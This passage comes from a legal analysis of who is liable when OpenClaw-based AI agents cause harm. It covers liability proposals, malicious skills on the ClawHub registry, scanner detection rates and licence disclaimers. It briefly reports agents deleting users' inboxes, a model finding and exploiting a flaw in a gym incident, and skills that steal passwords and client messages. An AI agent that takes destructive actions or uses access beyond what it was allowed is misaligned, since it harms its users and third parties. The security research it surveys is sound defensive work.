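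Some agents also use several models, perhaps an expensive one for planning and a cheap one for routine steps. Srinivasan (2026) proposes that legislators choose how to divide liability when several developers' agents act together. One option is to presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is primarily responsible. With OpenClaw, it is unclear whether that developer would be the planning model's provider, the maintainers or the user who put the agent together.

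### Blocking third-party frameworks

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Claude subscribers who used OpenClaw. Its reason was cost, but the decision showed that a provider can refuse to serve a framework it didn't build. If Willison is right that Claude was the model involved in the gym incident reported in August, the cutoff did not end all use of Claude with OpenClaw.

An injured person could use the cut-off in a negligence claim as evidence that Anthropic was able to stop OpenClaw agents when it wanted to. Suppose a provider received hundreds of reports that its model was deleting inboxes through one framework, and it had already blocked that framework once to save money. It would struggle to explain why it couldn't have suspended access again, or at least warned users, to prevent harm.

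But the power to refuse a customer is different from control over an agent's work. Anthropic could cut off OpenClaw's access, but that doesn't show it could see the boiler, set a minimum temperature or make OpenClaw ask for approval. Nor does it satisfy the directive's component rule, which concerns control by the manufacturer of the product that receives the component. Allowing OpenClaw back wouldn't by itself make Anthropic a co-author of every agent. The argument for control is stronger if a provider approves particular frameworks, sets safety conditions for them and checks that they comply.

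Courts should be careful about treating a provider's restrictions as evidence against it, because a provider that expected every restriction to count against it would have a reason to impose none. The restrictions are more relevant as examples of precautions that a reasonable company could take. A contractual ban on some uses raises separate questions about terms of service.

### Three proposals for developer liability

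Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

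The guest is such a third party. But Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to harm that developers' own agents cause. Anthropic could argue that an OpenClaw agent running on Claude is the user's agent, not Anthropic's. Whether the CLAIM Act covers user-configured agents would therefore depend on the final definition.

The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for American states, neither of which is law. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify advanced general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but a claimant would still have to prove a defect. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would not require a defect, but it would cover only catastrophic harm and only companies that have trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

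| Proposal | When the developer pays | Downloadable models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | When its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | No special rule reported | No special rule reported |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | When its model is defective and causes harm | A developer that releases weights can be a manufacturer | The original developer is liable unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
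| ARCH Act | When its model causes catastrophic harm | Liability for foreseeable harm within five years of release | The original developer stays liable for foreseeable harm unless its part was too remote |

The product liability bill defines alteration narrowly, excluding ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples), new instructions, and any change that the developer should have known the release would enable. Since developers know that people strip safety training from published models, they would probably stay liable for many of the resulting versions. By comparison, the AI LEAD Act makes deployers liable when they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

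The product liability bill could also make the user liable. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a covered model, even for their own purposes. It makes deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own acts were a legally sufficient cause. The user in the heating case might therefore have to pay the guest's whole claim and then seek a share from the provider. This is in tension with the institute's complaint that developers shift liability to people who can't test or fix their models.

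The ARCH Act exempts end users and those who build a model into an agent, though they could still face claims under other laws. Its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so the guest's broken hip is far from enough on its own. But deaths and injuries can accumulate over 12 months across all of a developer's models. The guest could in principle claim as one of 500 people seriously injured in separate accidents, though it would be difficult to find the other 499.

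### The argument for strict developer liability

The argument rests on three premises: the developer can best prevent the harm, victims can't prove fault, and whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. Both American parties support it in broad terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", although he favours relying on existing law.

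**The developer is best able to prevent the harm.** Only the developer decides how to train and test the model, and one improvement reaches every user. If better training reduced the expected loss of each of a million households by €5 a winter, it would be worth up to €5 million a winter. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

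With a user-configured agent, however, the user can often prevent harm more easily than the provider. In the heating case, the user can set a minimum temperature in five minutes, and no provider can do it for them. The argument that the provider is best placed to prevent harm is much stronger in the gym case, where the model found and used a flaw that its user had never heard of. A sensible rule would therefore keep careless users liable alongside the developer.

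The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety is held by a few companies. American claimants can demand internal documents during a lawsuit, but that is slow and expensive, and few people would do it over damage such as a burst pipe.

Strict liability removes only part of this burden, because the guest would still need to show that the model caused the accident. That may be the harder part to prove when the agent is assembled from four or five suppliers' parts. Better access to logs could help the guest more than a change in the standard of liability.

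Those who benefit from an agent should pay for the harm it causes. The provider earns money each time an agent uses its model, while the guest gains nothing from the agent and never agreed to the risk. The provider can also spread the cost of accidents across its customers through its prices.

The provider can't easily tell careful users from careless ones. Suppose a household's agent uses €10 of model access each winter. In the earlier example, the expected loss was €10 with a minimum temperature and €100 without one, so the full cost is €20 for a careful user and €110 for a careless one. If half the users are careful and the provider must charge everyone the same, it has to charge €65 to cover these costs, and careful users pay for the others. A provider might refuse to let agents control heating, which would prevent accidents but deprive careful users of a useful service. If the developer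 publishes the model's weights, there may be no price to raise, as with a volunteer's free program, unless the developer earns money from related services.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, adds that liability rules that differ from state to state would slow innovation and burden smaller developers, and that the norms of AI are still too immature for tort law. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. Immature norms are a reason for strict liability, since a court applying it doesn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable. The concern for small developers is more serious, because a large claim that a richer competitor would survive could bankrupt a start-up. The ARCH Act's computing threshold avoids most of that problem.

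Another objection is that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar who gives a qualified defence of negligence law for these models in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, raises this concern.

The objection is strongest against negligence, because there a developer can become liable by knowing about a danger. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident whether or not it knew, so it has more to gain from finding and fixing the fault. It may still prefer not to publish what it finds, since disclosure helps victims connect their injuries to the model. Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, which is meant to counter this, poor testing counts against the developer and courts can draw unfavourable conclusions from missing records.

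Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for audits and disclosure. Immunity would reduce the developer's legal risk from testing, but it could leave the guest with no one to sue who could pay. Legislators could instead bar claimants from using a company's voluntary safety tests as evidence of fault, but still require the company to pay when its model is defective.

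## Security tools, skill registries and skill authors

In the skill case, the model and the framework may have worked as their suppliers intended. A stranger published a skill that stole passwords and a folder of clients' messages, a registry listed it, a scanner passed it, and the user installed it. Since nobody can find the stranger, the user and the clients will want to know whether they can claim compensation from the registry or the scanner's maker.

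### What the tools do and what their makers promise

Skill scanners check a skill for signs of danger. VirusTotal, which Google owns, submits files to about 70 antivirus engines and reports how many flagged them. Static analysis searches a skill's code and text for dangerous patterns without running it. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses AI to assess, among other things, whether a skill requests more power than it needs for its stated purpose. Other tools work while the agent is running. Action filters check each command before it takes effect, isolated environments confine the agent to a sealed-off machine or network, and monitoring tools record what it does.

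Some makers of security tools promise much more than others. In a comment on the Krebs on Security article, Josh Devon described an open-source filter for OpenClaw that checks commands against fixed rules and blocks forbidden ones, regardless of what the agent decides. A filter like this has clearly failed if it lets a forbidden command through.

A scanner estimates risk, and its estimate can be wrong even when the software works as designed. VirusTotal (2026) wants its findings to become part of agents' decisions, "not something a human checks afterwards". OpenClaw was more cautious about its partnership with VirusTotal and called the scanning "not a silver bullet", according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The survey also describes free scanners that are themselves skills, and a scoring system that labels anything above 80 "safe".

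### How many malicious skills the scanners catch

Macquarie University explains that a malicious skill can do far more damage than an ordinary application because OpenClaw has access to the computer's command line. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages from the same campaign, roughly 20% of listed skills, and *SoK* puts the malicious share at 36.8%.

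The registry's own figure for 31 May is much lower. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills, of which ClawHub's automated review had labelled 206 (0.3%) malicious and another 37.8% "suspicious", meaning that someone should review them before trusting them. The counts come from different dates and use different definitions, so no single percentage describes the registry. The problem continued after the spring. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found skills that turned malicious after publication, including one family with 1.7 million downloads.

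Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, also compared three scanners. At least one of them flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry had labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, which mainly looks for excessive authority, flagged 7%. For about a quarter of these skills, no scanner reported a problem, and the registry's review relied on other information, such as where the skill came from. An AI model produced the registry's labels, so these figures can't show which scanner was right.

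Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, used human judgement instead. Two people with software-security experience assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used those answers to estimate the scanners' performance on a pool of 276 skills:

| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
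|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. They were looking for any concern that deserved human attention, a much wider category than malware, and the pool was too small and unusual to represent the whole registry. Still, one clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Users often have little other evidence, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

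A skill can pass several security audits and still be malicious. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that in November the company AIR Security found a malicious skill for coding agents on another registry, skills.sh, where it had passed three audits.

### Products whose purpose is to prevent damage

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a smoke alarm that stays silent can be defective even though it didn't start the fire. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", Article 7(2)(i) requires courts to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the smoke alarm as its example, and a skill scanner fits the description equally well. But the failure is only one of the circumstances a court must weigh, so a scanner can fail without being defective.

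Suppose a company sells a scanner that misses one malicious skill in a hundred, and a customer installs one that it missed. Every copy of the scanner is the same, and the customer received what the company designed, so the question is whether people are entitled to expect a better design. Nobody would accept a batch of smoke alarms in which one in a hundred was dead, but that case is different because each dead alarm falls short of the others in the batch.

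With a miss rate of 1%, this scanner would miss about two of the 206 malicious skills in ClawHub's figures for May. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 67,247 skills, it would raise about 670 false alarms. If the company could catch one more malicious skill only by raising the false alarm rate to 5%, users would see about 2,700 more false alarms, and many would start to ignore the scanner's warnings. The public can't reasonably expect a scanner to catch every malicious skill, so a 1% miss rate is better described as a known limit than as a defect.

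That answer could change depending on why the scanner missed the skill. The scanner is probably defective if security companies had already identified the skill and the scanner's database should have contained it, or if the scan crashed but the screen displayed "clean". Advertising complete protection would also count against the company.

The directive gives the user little help in the skill case. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy, which are the main losses from the emptied bank account and the published messages. It would help if the skill had destroyed the user's private photographs.

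Even then, a user who saw only a badge on the registry's page might not have a claim. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained harmful health advice. A registry could argue that its badge is likewise only information. The user would answer that faulty software produced the badge, and that the new directive covers software even when people access it online. No court appears to have decided the question.

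### Negligent undertaking and reliance

American law doesn't normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a thief. But under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on the job of protecting others may owe them reasonable care. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after a lighthouse allegedly went dark. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

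The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law applies the doctrine to both paid and unpaid services. The doctrine covers a provider that undertakes a service it should recognise as necessary for someone's protection and performs it carelessly. The provider is liable for the resulting physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk or if the harm happened because someone relied on the service. An injured outsider can also claim if the provider had taken over a duty that its customer owed them.

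Suppose the skill in the heating case was malicious and a scanning company had carelessly passed it. If the user installed the skill because of the clean result, that reliance is enough to support the guest's claim, even though the guest had never heard of the scanner. If the user never looked at the result, the guest would have to satisfy one of the other conditions. The outcome is less clear if the agent consults the scanner and installs the skill on its own. A court could reasonably decide that the user relied on the scanner by setting up the agent to check it.

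*Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian case about shoes, is a useful comparison for security badges. A woman said she had slipped because her new shoes, which carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, were dangerously slippery. The appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes, but rejected her claim for strict liability. A "safe" badge resembles that seal, while "no known malware found" is a much weaker assurance and gives the user less reason to drop other precautions.

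The undertaking rule in the *Restatement* covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't cover the emptied bank account. Its rule on misinformation covers financial loss, but only where the defendant had a business or financial interest and supplied the information to guide others in business transactions. A freelancer who installed the skill for work would have a better claim than someone who installed it to organise recipes.

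The European Court of Justice considered a similar question about certification in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017). A woman with defective breast implants had sued the body that certified the manufacturer's quality system. The court held that the body had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. It left the body's liability to patients to national law. If a scanning company received credible reports of problems with a skill it had passed, judges would probably ask whether it acted on them.

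### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's claim that CrowdStrike had barely tested the update and had not released it in stages. CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems and its refusal of help.

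In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, which in Georgia means a lack of even slight care. She relied on Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. She also allowed a claim for computer trespass, based on alleged unauthorised access to Delta's systems. The contract may cap the damages.

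Reports differ on how much of the case survived. ch-aviation writes that everything except two withdrawn claims could proceed, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that the fraud, product liability and deceptive-practices claims failed. The judge had to assume at that stage that Delta's allegations were true. No trial or later ruling on CrowdStrike's liability appears to have followed by early December 2026.

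Delta's passengers have had more success suing the airline than suing CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike announced in June 2025 that a federal court had dismissed a class action against it because federal airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reported that another federal judge let passengers pursue some claims against Delta in January 2026. These rulings depend partly on special rules for airlines, but a business that uses a security product can evidently face claims from its customers when the product fails.

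The case is an imperfect guide to liability for missed attacks, because CrowdStrike's software crashed computers that would have kept running without it. A scanner that misses a malicious skill usually leaves the user no worse off than without one, unless the user took the risk because of the clean result. The user must also prove that a carefully built scanner would have caught the skill. CrowdStrike could allegedly have found its error with one simple test, but no such test reveals everything a scanner will miss. The ruling would be more useful to someone whose security tool wrongly flagged their own files as malware and deleted them.

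### The skill's author

The thief in the skill case committed crimes and is liable for the whole loss under any legal system, but used a false name, so victims can't collect damages without finding out who the thief is. Most skill authors are honest, and their liability depends on why they published the skill and what went wrong.

The open-source exclusion normally protects a volunteer from strict liability, though not from a claim for carelessness. It is less likely to protect a business. ClawHub's *RADAAR* page, for example, offers a plugin that connects OpenClaw to a company's social-media management service. Because the plugin leads people to a paid service, the company would probably be strictly liable if a defect in the plugin destroyed a customer's private files.

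An honest author can also lose control of a project. In the campaign AIR Security uncovered, the attackers used a stolen access key to alter 20 genuine developers' projects. Recital 49 of the directive exempts manufacturers who prove that somebody else released the product against their will. A victim could still try to sue the developer for negligence if the developer had left the key in public view.

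### The registry

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a registry that stores other people's uploads is not liable for an illegal upload if it doesn't know about it and removes it promptly after finding out. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor uploads, and a registry doesn't lose its protection merely because it scans them voluntarily. But if somebody sends ClawHub convincing evidence about the malicious skill on Monday and the user installs it on Friday, the registry may have lost its protection. Even then, the user must establish liability under national law, for example by proving that a careful registry would have removed the skill by Thursday.

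The Product Liability Directive adds a rule for online platforms on which consumers can make contracts with traders. Such a platform can be liable like a distributor if two further conditions apply:

- it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or a trader under its control, is the supplier;
- it fails, within a month of the injured person's request, to identify a responsible business in the EU or whoever supplied the product to it.

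A hobbyist's free skill will rarely meet these conditions, because a hobbyist isn't a trader and ClawHub displays the publisher's name. But an add-on's own name can suggest the wrong publisher. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-written news item, reports that in June Manifold Security found 23 add-ons whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although their publishers weren't connected with the project. ClawHub removed them within days, and there was no evidence that they contained malicious code. If a trader had sold a defective add-on under such a name, a customer could plausibly have believed that it came from OpenClaw.

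In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents claimants from treating a website as the publisher of what others post. It probably wouldn't protect a security badge that a registry gives a skill, because the badge is the registry's own statement. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a claim against a modelling website's owner that allegedly knew two men were using the site to find rape victims and failed to warn its users. Users who had installed a malicious skill could make a similar argument against a registry that deleted it without telling them, but they would still have to show that the registry owed them a duty to warn.

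The standard of reasonable care for a registry has also changed quickly. According to *SoK*, ClawHub began without automated scanning and later introduced daily re-scans. Because skills can turn malicious after publication, a registry would now find it hard to defend checking each one only once.

### The scanner and the user

If the scanner missed a new and well-disguised skill, the scanner's maker is probably not liable to anyone. The user then bears the loss of the stolen money, except for anything the bank has to refund, and must deal with the clients' claims.

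A clean result is some evidence that the user took care. It would probably be enough for a skill that can only read the weather forecast, but it is weaker evidence for a skill running on a laptop full of confidential messages, where a careful professional would also have isolated the agent. James Wilson of the security news show Risky Business told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw without isolating it. Ignoring a "suspicious" label would count against the user, but less than ignoring a warning usually would, because ClawHub had put that label on more than a third of its skills.

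In the EU, the clients can rely on data protection law, since the household exception doesn't cover their messages. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation holding the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, so the user would need more evidence than a badge.

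Small changes to the facts would move the responsibility:

| What happened | Who is probably liable, besides the thief |
|---|---|
| The registry ignored convincing evidence about the skill | The registry, if national law covers the loss, and possibly the user towards the clients |
| The scanner's database already listed the skill, but the scan passed it | The scanning company, if the claimant can recover that kind of loss |
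| The user dismissed a specific warning about stolen passwords | The user towards the clients, with little or no claim for the user's own money |
| The skill was new, and everyone took appropriate care | Nobody |

### A free, open-source scanner

Mohib Shaikh publishes ClawVet, a scanner for OpenClaw skills, on GitHub (*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, 2026). The directive doesn't apply to such a tool if its developer gives it away outside any commercial activity, even if it misses every malicious skill.

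A volunteer can still be negligent, and the American doctrine of undertaking expressly covers unpaid help. But publishing a scanner is different from promising to check somebody's skills, and the developer may not know who runs the scanner, on which skills or in which version. A court would therefore probably find an undertaking only if the developer had done something more, such as running a public scanning service.

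A registry that runs the same free scanner and displays the results has a much closer connection to the user than the volunteer does, because it chose the tool and invited people to rely on the results. If the registry knows the scanner misses many malicious skills but still labels every passing skill "safe", the user has a better negligence claim against the registry than against the volunteer.

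## Licence disclaimers, terms of service and warnings

OpenClaw's maintainers can answer a negligence claim by pointing to their licence, as Steinberger has already done. Claw Times, drawing on Business Insider, reports that a user spent over eight hours setting up OpenClaw to work on confidential board documents, then found invented data and wrong calculations in the results and asked for a refund. Steinberger posted the request on X and offered a full refund, although the user had paid nothing. When a commenter objected that many countries provide remedies for such damage, Steinberger referred to the licence terms.

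Whether that reply would succeed in court depends on who is suing, what they lost and which country's law applies. It also depends on the kind of disclaimer, because people use the word for four different things:

| Kind | What it does | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Licence exclusion | Rules out any promise of quality and any liability | At most, people who use the software under the licence |
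| Liability cap | Limits how much a customer can recover, often to the fees paid | The customer |
| Indemnity | Makes the user cover the company's losses if someone else sues it | The user |
| Warning | Gives information about a danger | Nobody, though a court can use it as evidence |

### OpenClaw's licence

OpenClaw's *Credits* page lists the licence as MIT and the copyright holder as the OpenClaw Foundation. The standard text of that licence, reproduced in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), provides the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". It also states that "in no event shall the authors or copyright holders be liable", whether the claim is in "contract, tort or otherwise".

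A warranty is a promise about quality. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, adds some of these promises to sales of goods unless the parties opt out. The warranty of merchantability, for instance, is a dealer's promise that the goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary purposes. Someone who gives software away has an obvious reason not to make that promise.

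The exclusion protects "authors or copyright holders", which includes both the foundation and the volunteers, since contributors normally own the copyright in what they add. It doesn't list sponsors, the registry or the company whose model the agent runs on. Some skills come with their own licences, and others have none.

Anyone who passes on a copy of MIT software must include the licence, so the exclusion should reach every new user. According to *The MIT License, Line by Line*, compliance with this condition "is breaking down", especially among web developers. A user who paid a stranger to install OpenClaw may never have seen the text. Lawyers also disagree about whether a public licence is a contract or a one-way permission with conditions. If it isn't a contract, the maintainers will find it harder to show that the user agreed to give up a claim.

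### The terms of model providers and security companies

Customers of model providers accept longer terms when they open an account. Companies revise these terms often, so a court would need the version that the user accepted. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individuals outside Europe capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms used the greater of $100 or six months' payments, and Google's general terms used the greater of $200 or 12 months' payments. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240 under OpenAI's and Google's terms and $120 under Anthropic's.

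Anthropic's terms expressly covered agents and made users responsible for actions its services took on their instructions. OpenAI and Google required business users to indemnify them, so if a third party sued OpenAI over a business customer's use of its model, the customer had to cover the cost.

OpenClaw users can easily come under the stricter business terms without running a business. A user who connects a model with an API key rather than a subscription has normally accepted the provider's terms for developers and companies. Anthropic described its version of these terms as not intended for consumers. OpenAI's version required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from applications they built on its models, and an agent assembled at home could count as such an application.

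In the EU, whether the user is a consumer depends on the purpose of the contract, not on such a label. On that basis, the Court of Justice held in *Costea* (2015) that a lawyer who takes out a loan for private purposes is a consumer. A user who told the provider that they were a business might find it harder to rely on that ruling.

Security companies also cap their liability. In August 2024, CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims.

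### People who agreed to nothing

The stranger at the gym, the guest in the heating case and the clients in the skill case had no accounts with Anthropic and had not installed OpenClaw. A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it, so neither the MIT licence nor a provider's terms would defeat their claims. Those claims may still fail for other reasons, and the stranger's probably would.

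A contract between the user and a client can bind the client to a limit on damages, even though the MIT licence can't. For example, a freelancer's contract with a company might limit damages to €5,000.

In many US states, a seller's warranty also protects a guest in the buyer's home who is injured because the goods don't meet it. If the user had bought the framework, the guest could perhaps rely on the seller's warranty to the user, unless the seller had validly excluded every warranty. Even then, the guest would still have any claim in negligence or product liability, because those claims don't come from the sale.

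An indemnity can change who finally pays, but it can't reduce what the guest receives. Suppose the guest recovers €60,000 from the model provider, which then demands the same amount from the user under the indemnity. Even a careful user would then pay for a flaw in the provider's model. German courts rarely accept standard terms that make a private customer liable without fault, and courts elsewhere in the EU could reach the same result under the rules on unfair terms. American courts usually require clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's negligence. A business that accepts a clearly worded indemnity has much less protection than a private customer.

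### The user's own claim under EU law

Disclaimers matter most when the user is the person harmed, as in the inbox case. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude a company's liability under the directive to an injured person. If a company sells a framework for €10 a month and a defect in it injures the user, a clause capping damages at a year's fees, €120, has no effect. National law may not cap this liability either.

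Article 15 protects only claims that the directive allows. It doesn't help the user with the faulty board documents, because the directive probably doesn't apply to OpenClaw and doesn't cover business data or purely financial loss. The disclaimer might therefore apply to that claim unless another rule invalidates it.

The Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 covers standard terms in contracts between businesses and consumers. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude a business's liability when its act or omission kills or injures a consumer. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands. A private user could use this rule to challenge a provider's $100 cap, even if the contract specifies Californian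 law. Consumers generally keep the mandatory protection of their home country's law when a company directs its business there.

The foundation's non-profit status wouldn't settle whether it is a business. In *Karel de Grote* (2018), the Court of Justice applied the Unfair Terms Directive to a Belgian college that had let a student pay her fees in interest-free instalments. But that student was paying, and it is less certain that someone who downloads a free program has a consumer contract with the foundation.

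A 2019 directive on digital content also gives consumers rights when paid software or an online service doesn't perform as they can reasonably expect, and a company can't remove those rights through its terms. The directive excludes free open-source software on nearly the same conditions as the Product Liability Directive does. It leaves damages to national law, so the result will differ between countries.

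### Gifts and standard terms in Germany

Under the German Civil Code, standard terms can't exclude liability for negligently injuring someone, or for any other harm caused by gross negligence (a serious disregard of obvious precautions). The MIT licence excludes all liability. German courts strike out such a clause entirely rather than narrowing it to what the law permits, and apply the ordinary statutory rules instead.

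Even if the disclaimer is invalid, those rules may still give the maintainers much of the protection it was meant to provide. Many German lawyers regard free software as a gift, and section 521 of the Code makes a donor liable only for intent and gross negligence. A donor is liable for defects in the gift itself only if they fraudulently concealed them.

In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, extended the donor's lighter standard of liability to tort claims connected with the gift. The case involved a company that gave a farmer potato pulp as feed, which harmed his bulls. By the same reasoning, a user whose photographs disappeared because of a bug in OpenClaw would have to prove gross negligence, not just an ordinary programming mistake.

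No higher German court appears to have applied that reasoning to open-source software. Some lawyers object that a developer who publishes code gives nothing up, unlike the company that gave away its potato pulp. The comparison is also weaker if the free program promotes a paid service. It shouldn't apply at all to the guest in the heating case, who received no gift and so would need to prove only ordinary negligence.

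### The user's own claim under American law

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who excludes the warranty of merchantability in writing must normally make the wording conspicuous, which is why many licences put the disclaimer in capitals. The phrase "as is" can also exclude implied warranties, unless the circumstances suggest otherwise. A developer who offers a free download may not need either kind of wording, because the Code implies these warranties into sales, and a court could decide that the download was not a sale.

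The law restricts disclaimers more when someone has been hurt. Under the Code, a court must presume that limiting damages for a personal injury caused by consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. This presumption doesn't apply to commercial losses. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a car's steering failed and the buyer's wife was injured. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the carmaker's printed form, which limited the remedy to replacement parts. The *Restatement* on product liability now states that disclaimers don't bar valid claims for injuries caused by new products.

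Courts are likely to be much less sympathetic to a business that has lost only money. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a software bug caused a building firm to bid $1.95 million too low for a project. Washington's supreme court enforced a licence term limiting the firm's recovery to the price of the software. If someone sued over OpenClaw's errors in their board documents, the maintainers would rely on this decision, and because OpenClaw is free, the same limit would leave nothing to recover.

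States differ on whether people can waive a negligence claim in advance, but most won't enforce such a waiver against a claim of gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm monitoring company had allegedly ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that contract clauses excluding or capping the company's liability would not protect it if it had been grossly negligent. A maker of agent security tools that ignored alerts from those tools would be in a similar position. This rule is also why gross negligence is so important to Delta's case.

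### Court decisions on free software

Courts have enforced open-source licences in disputes over copying. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeal court held that the developer of free model-railway software could sue for copyright infringement when a company reused his code without following the licence. A Munich court had enforced the GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, in 2004. Neither case involved anyone harmed by the software.

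*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) concerned a free program that wasn't open source. Users had downloaded it by clicking a button, and the licence terms appeared only if they scrolled down the page. A federal appeal court held that the terms didn't bind the users because a reasonable person wouldn't have noticed them. An OpenClaw user who types an installation command and never opens the licence file could make the same argument against the maintainers. The argument would be weaker coming from an experienced programmer, who knows that almost all free code comes with a disclaimer.

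No court in the EU or the United States appears to have decided whether the disclaimer in the MIT licence defeats an injured user's negligence claim. Judging by existing law, the disclaimer would usually fail in German cases of physical injury and would be most likely to hold against an American business that has lost only money. Its chance of holding against a private user who has lost photographs is somewhere between the two.

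### How a warning can still count

A warning can be evidence of what the user knew, and ignoring a clear danger may reduce the user's damages. "This setting lets the agent delete files without asking" could count heavily against a user who lost files that way. "AI can make mistakes" would count for little, because it doesn't identify the danger or how to avoid it. Even with a specific warning, a user doesn't give up a claim by reading it, and it can't make an otherwise defective product safe under the EU directive.

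Warnings can also be used against whoever publishes them. OpenClaw's documentation describes instructions typed into the chat as soft guidance. If a user relied on such an instruction today and lost an inbox, the maintainers could argue that the user should have known better. The user could answer that the documentation shows the maintainers knew about the danger and still let the agent delete messages without a firm check.

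The German case about Google's AI search summaries tests a related defence, that users can check an AI's answers for themselves. Two Munich publishers complained that the summaries associated them with scams and subscription traps. The summaries appeared when someone searched for one publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One summary began by confirming the suspicion of a scam and ended with advice for victims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies the summaries mentioned.

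On 28 May 2026, LG München I, a regional court in Munich, granted most of the injunction the publishers had asked for. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker isn't normally excused just because further research could disprove the statement. It drew a comparison with newspapers, where a self-contained front-page headline can be unlawful whatever the article inside says, because some people read only the front page. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

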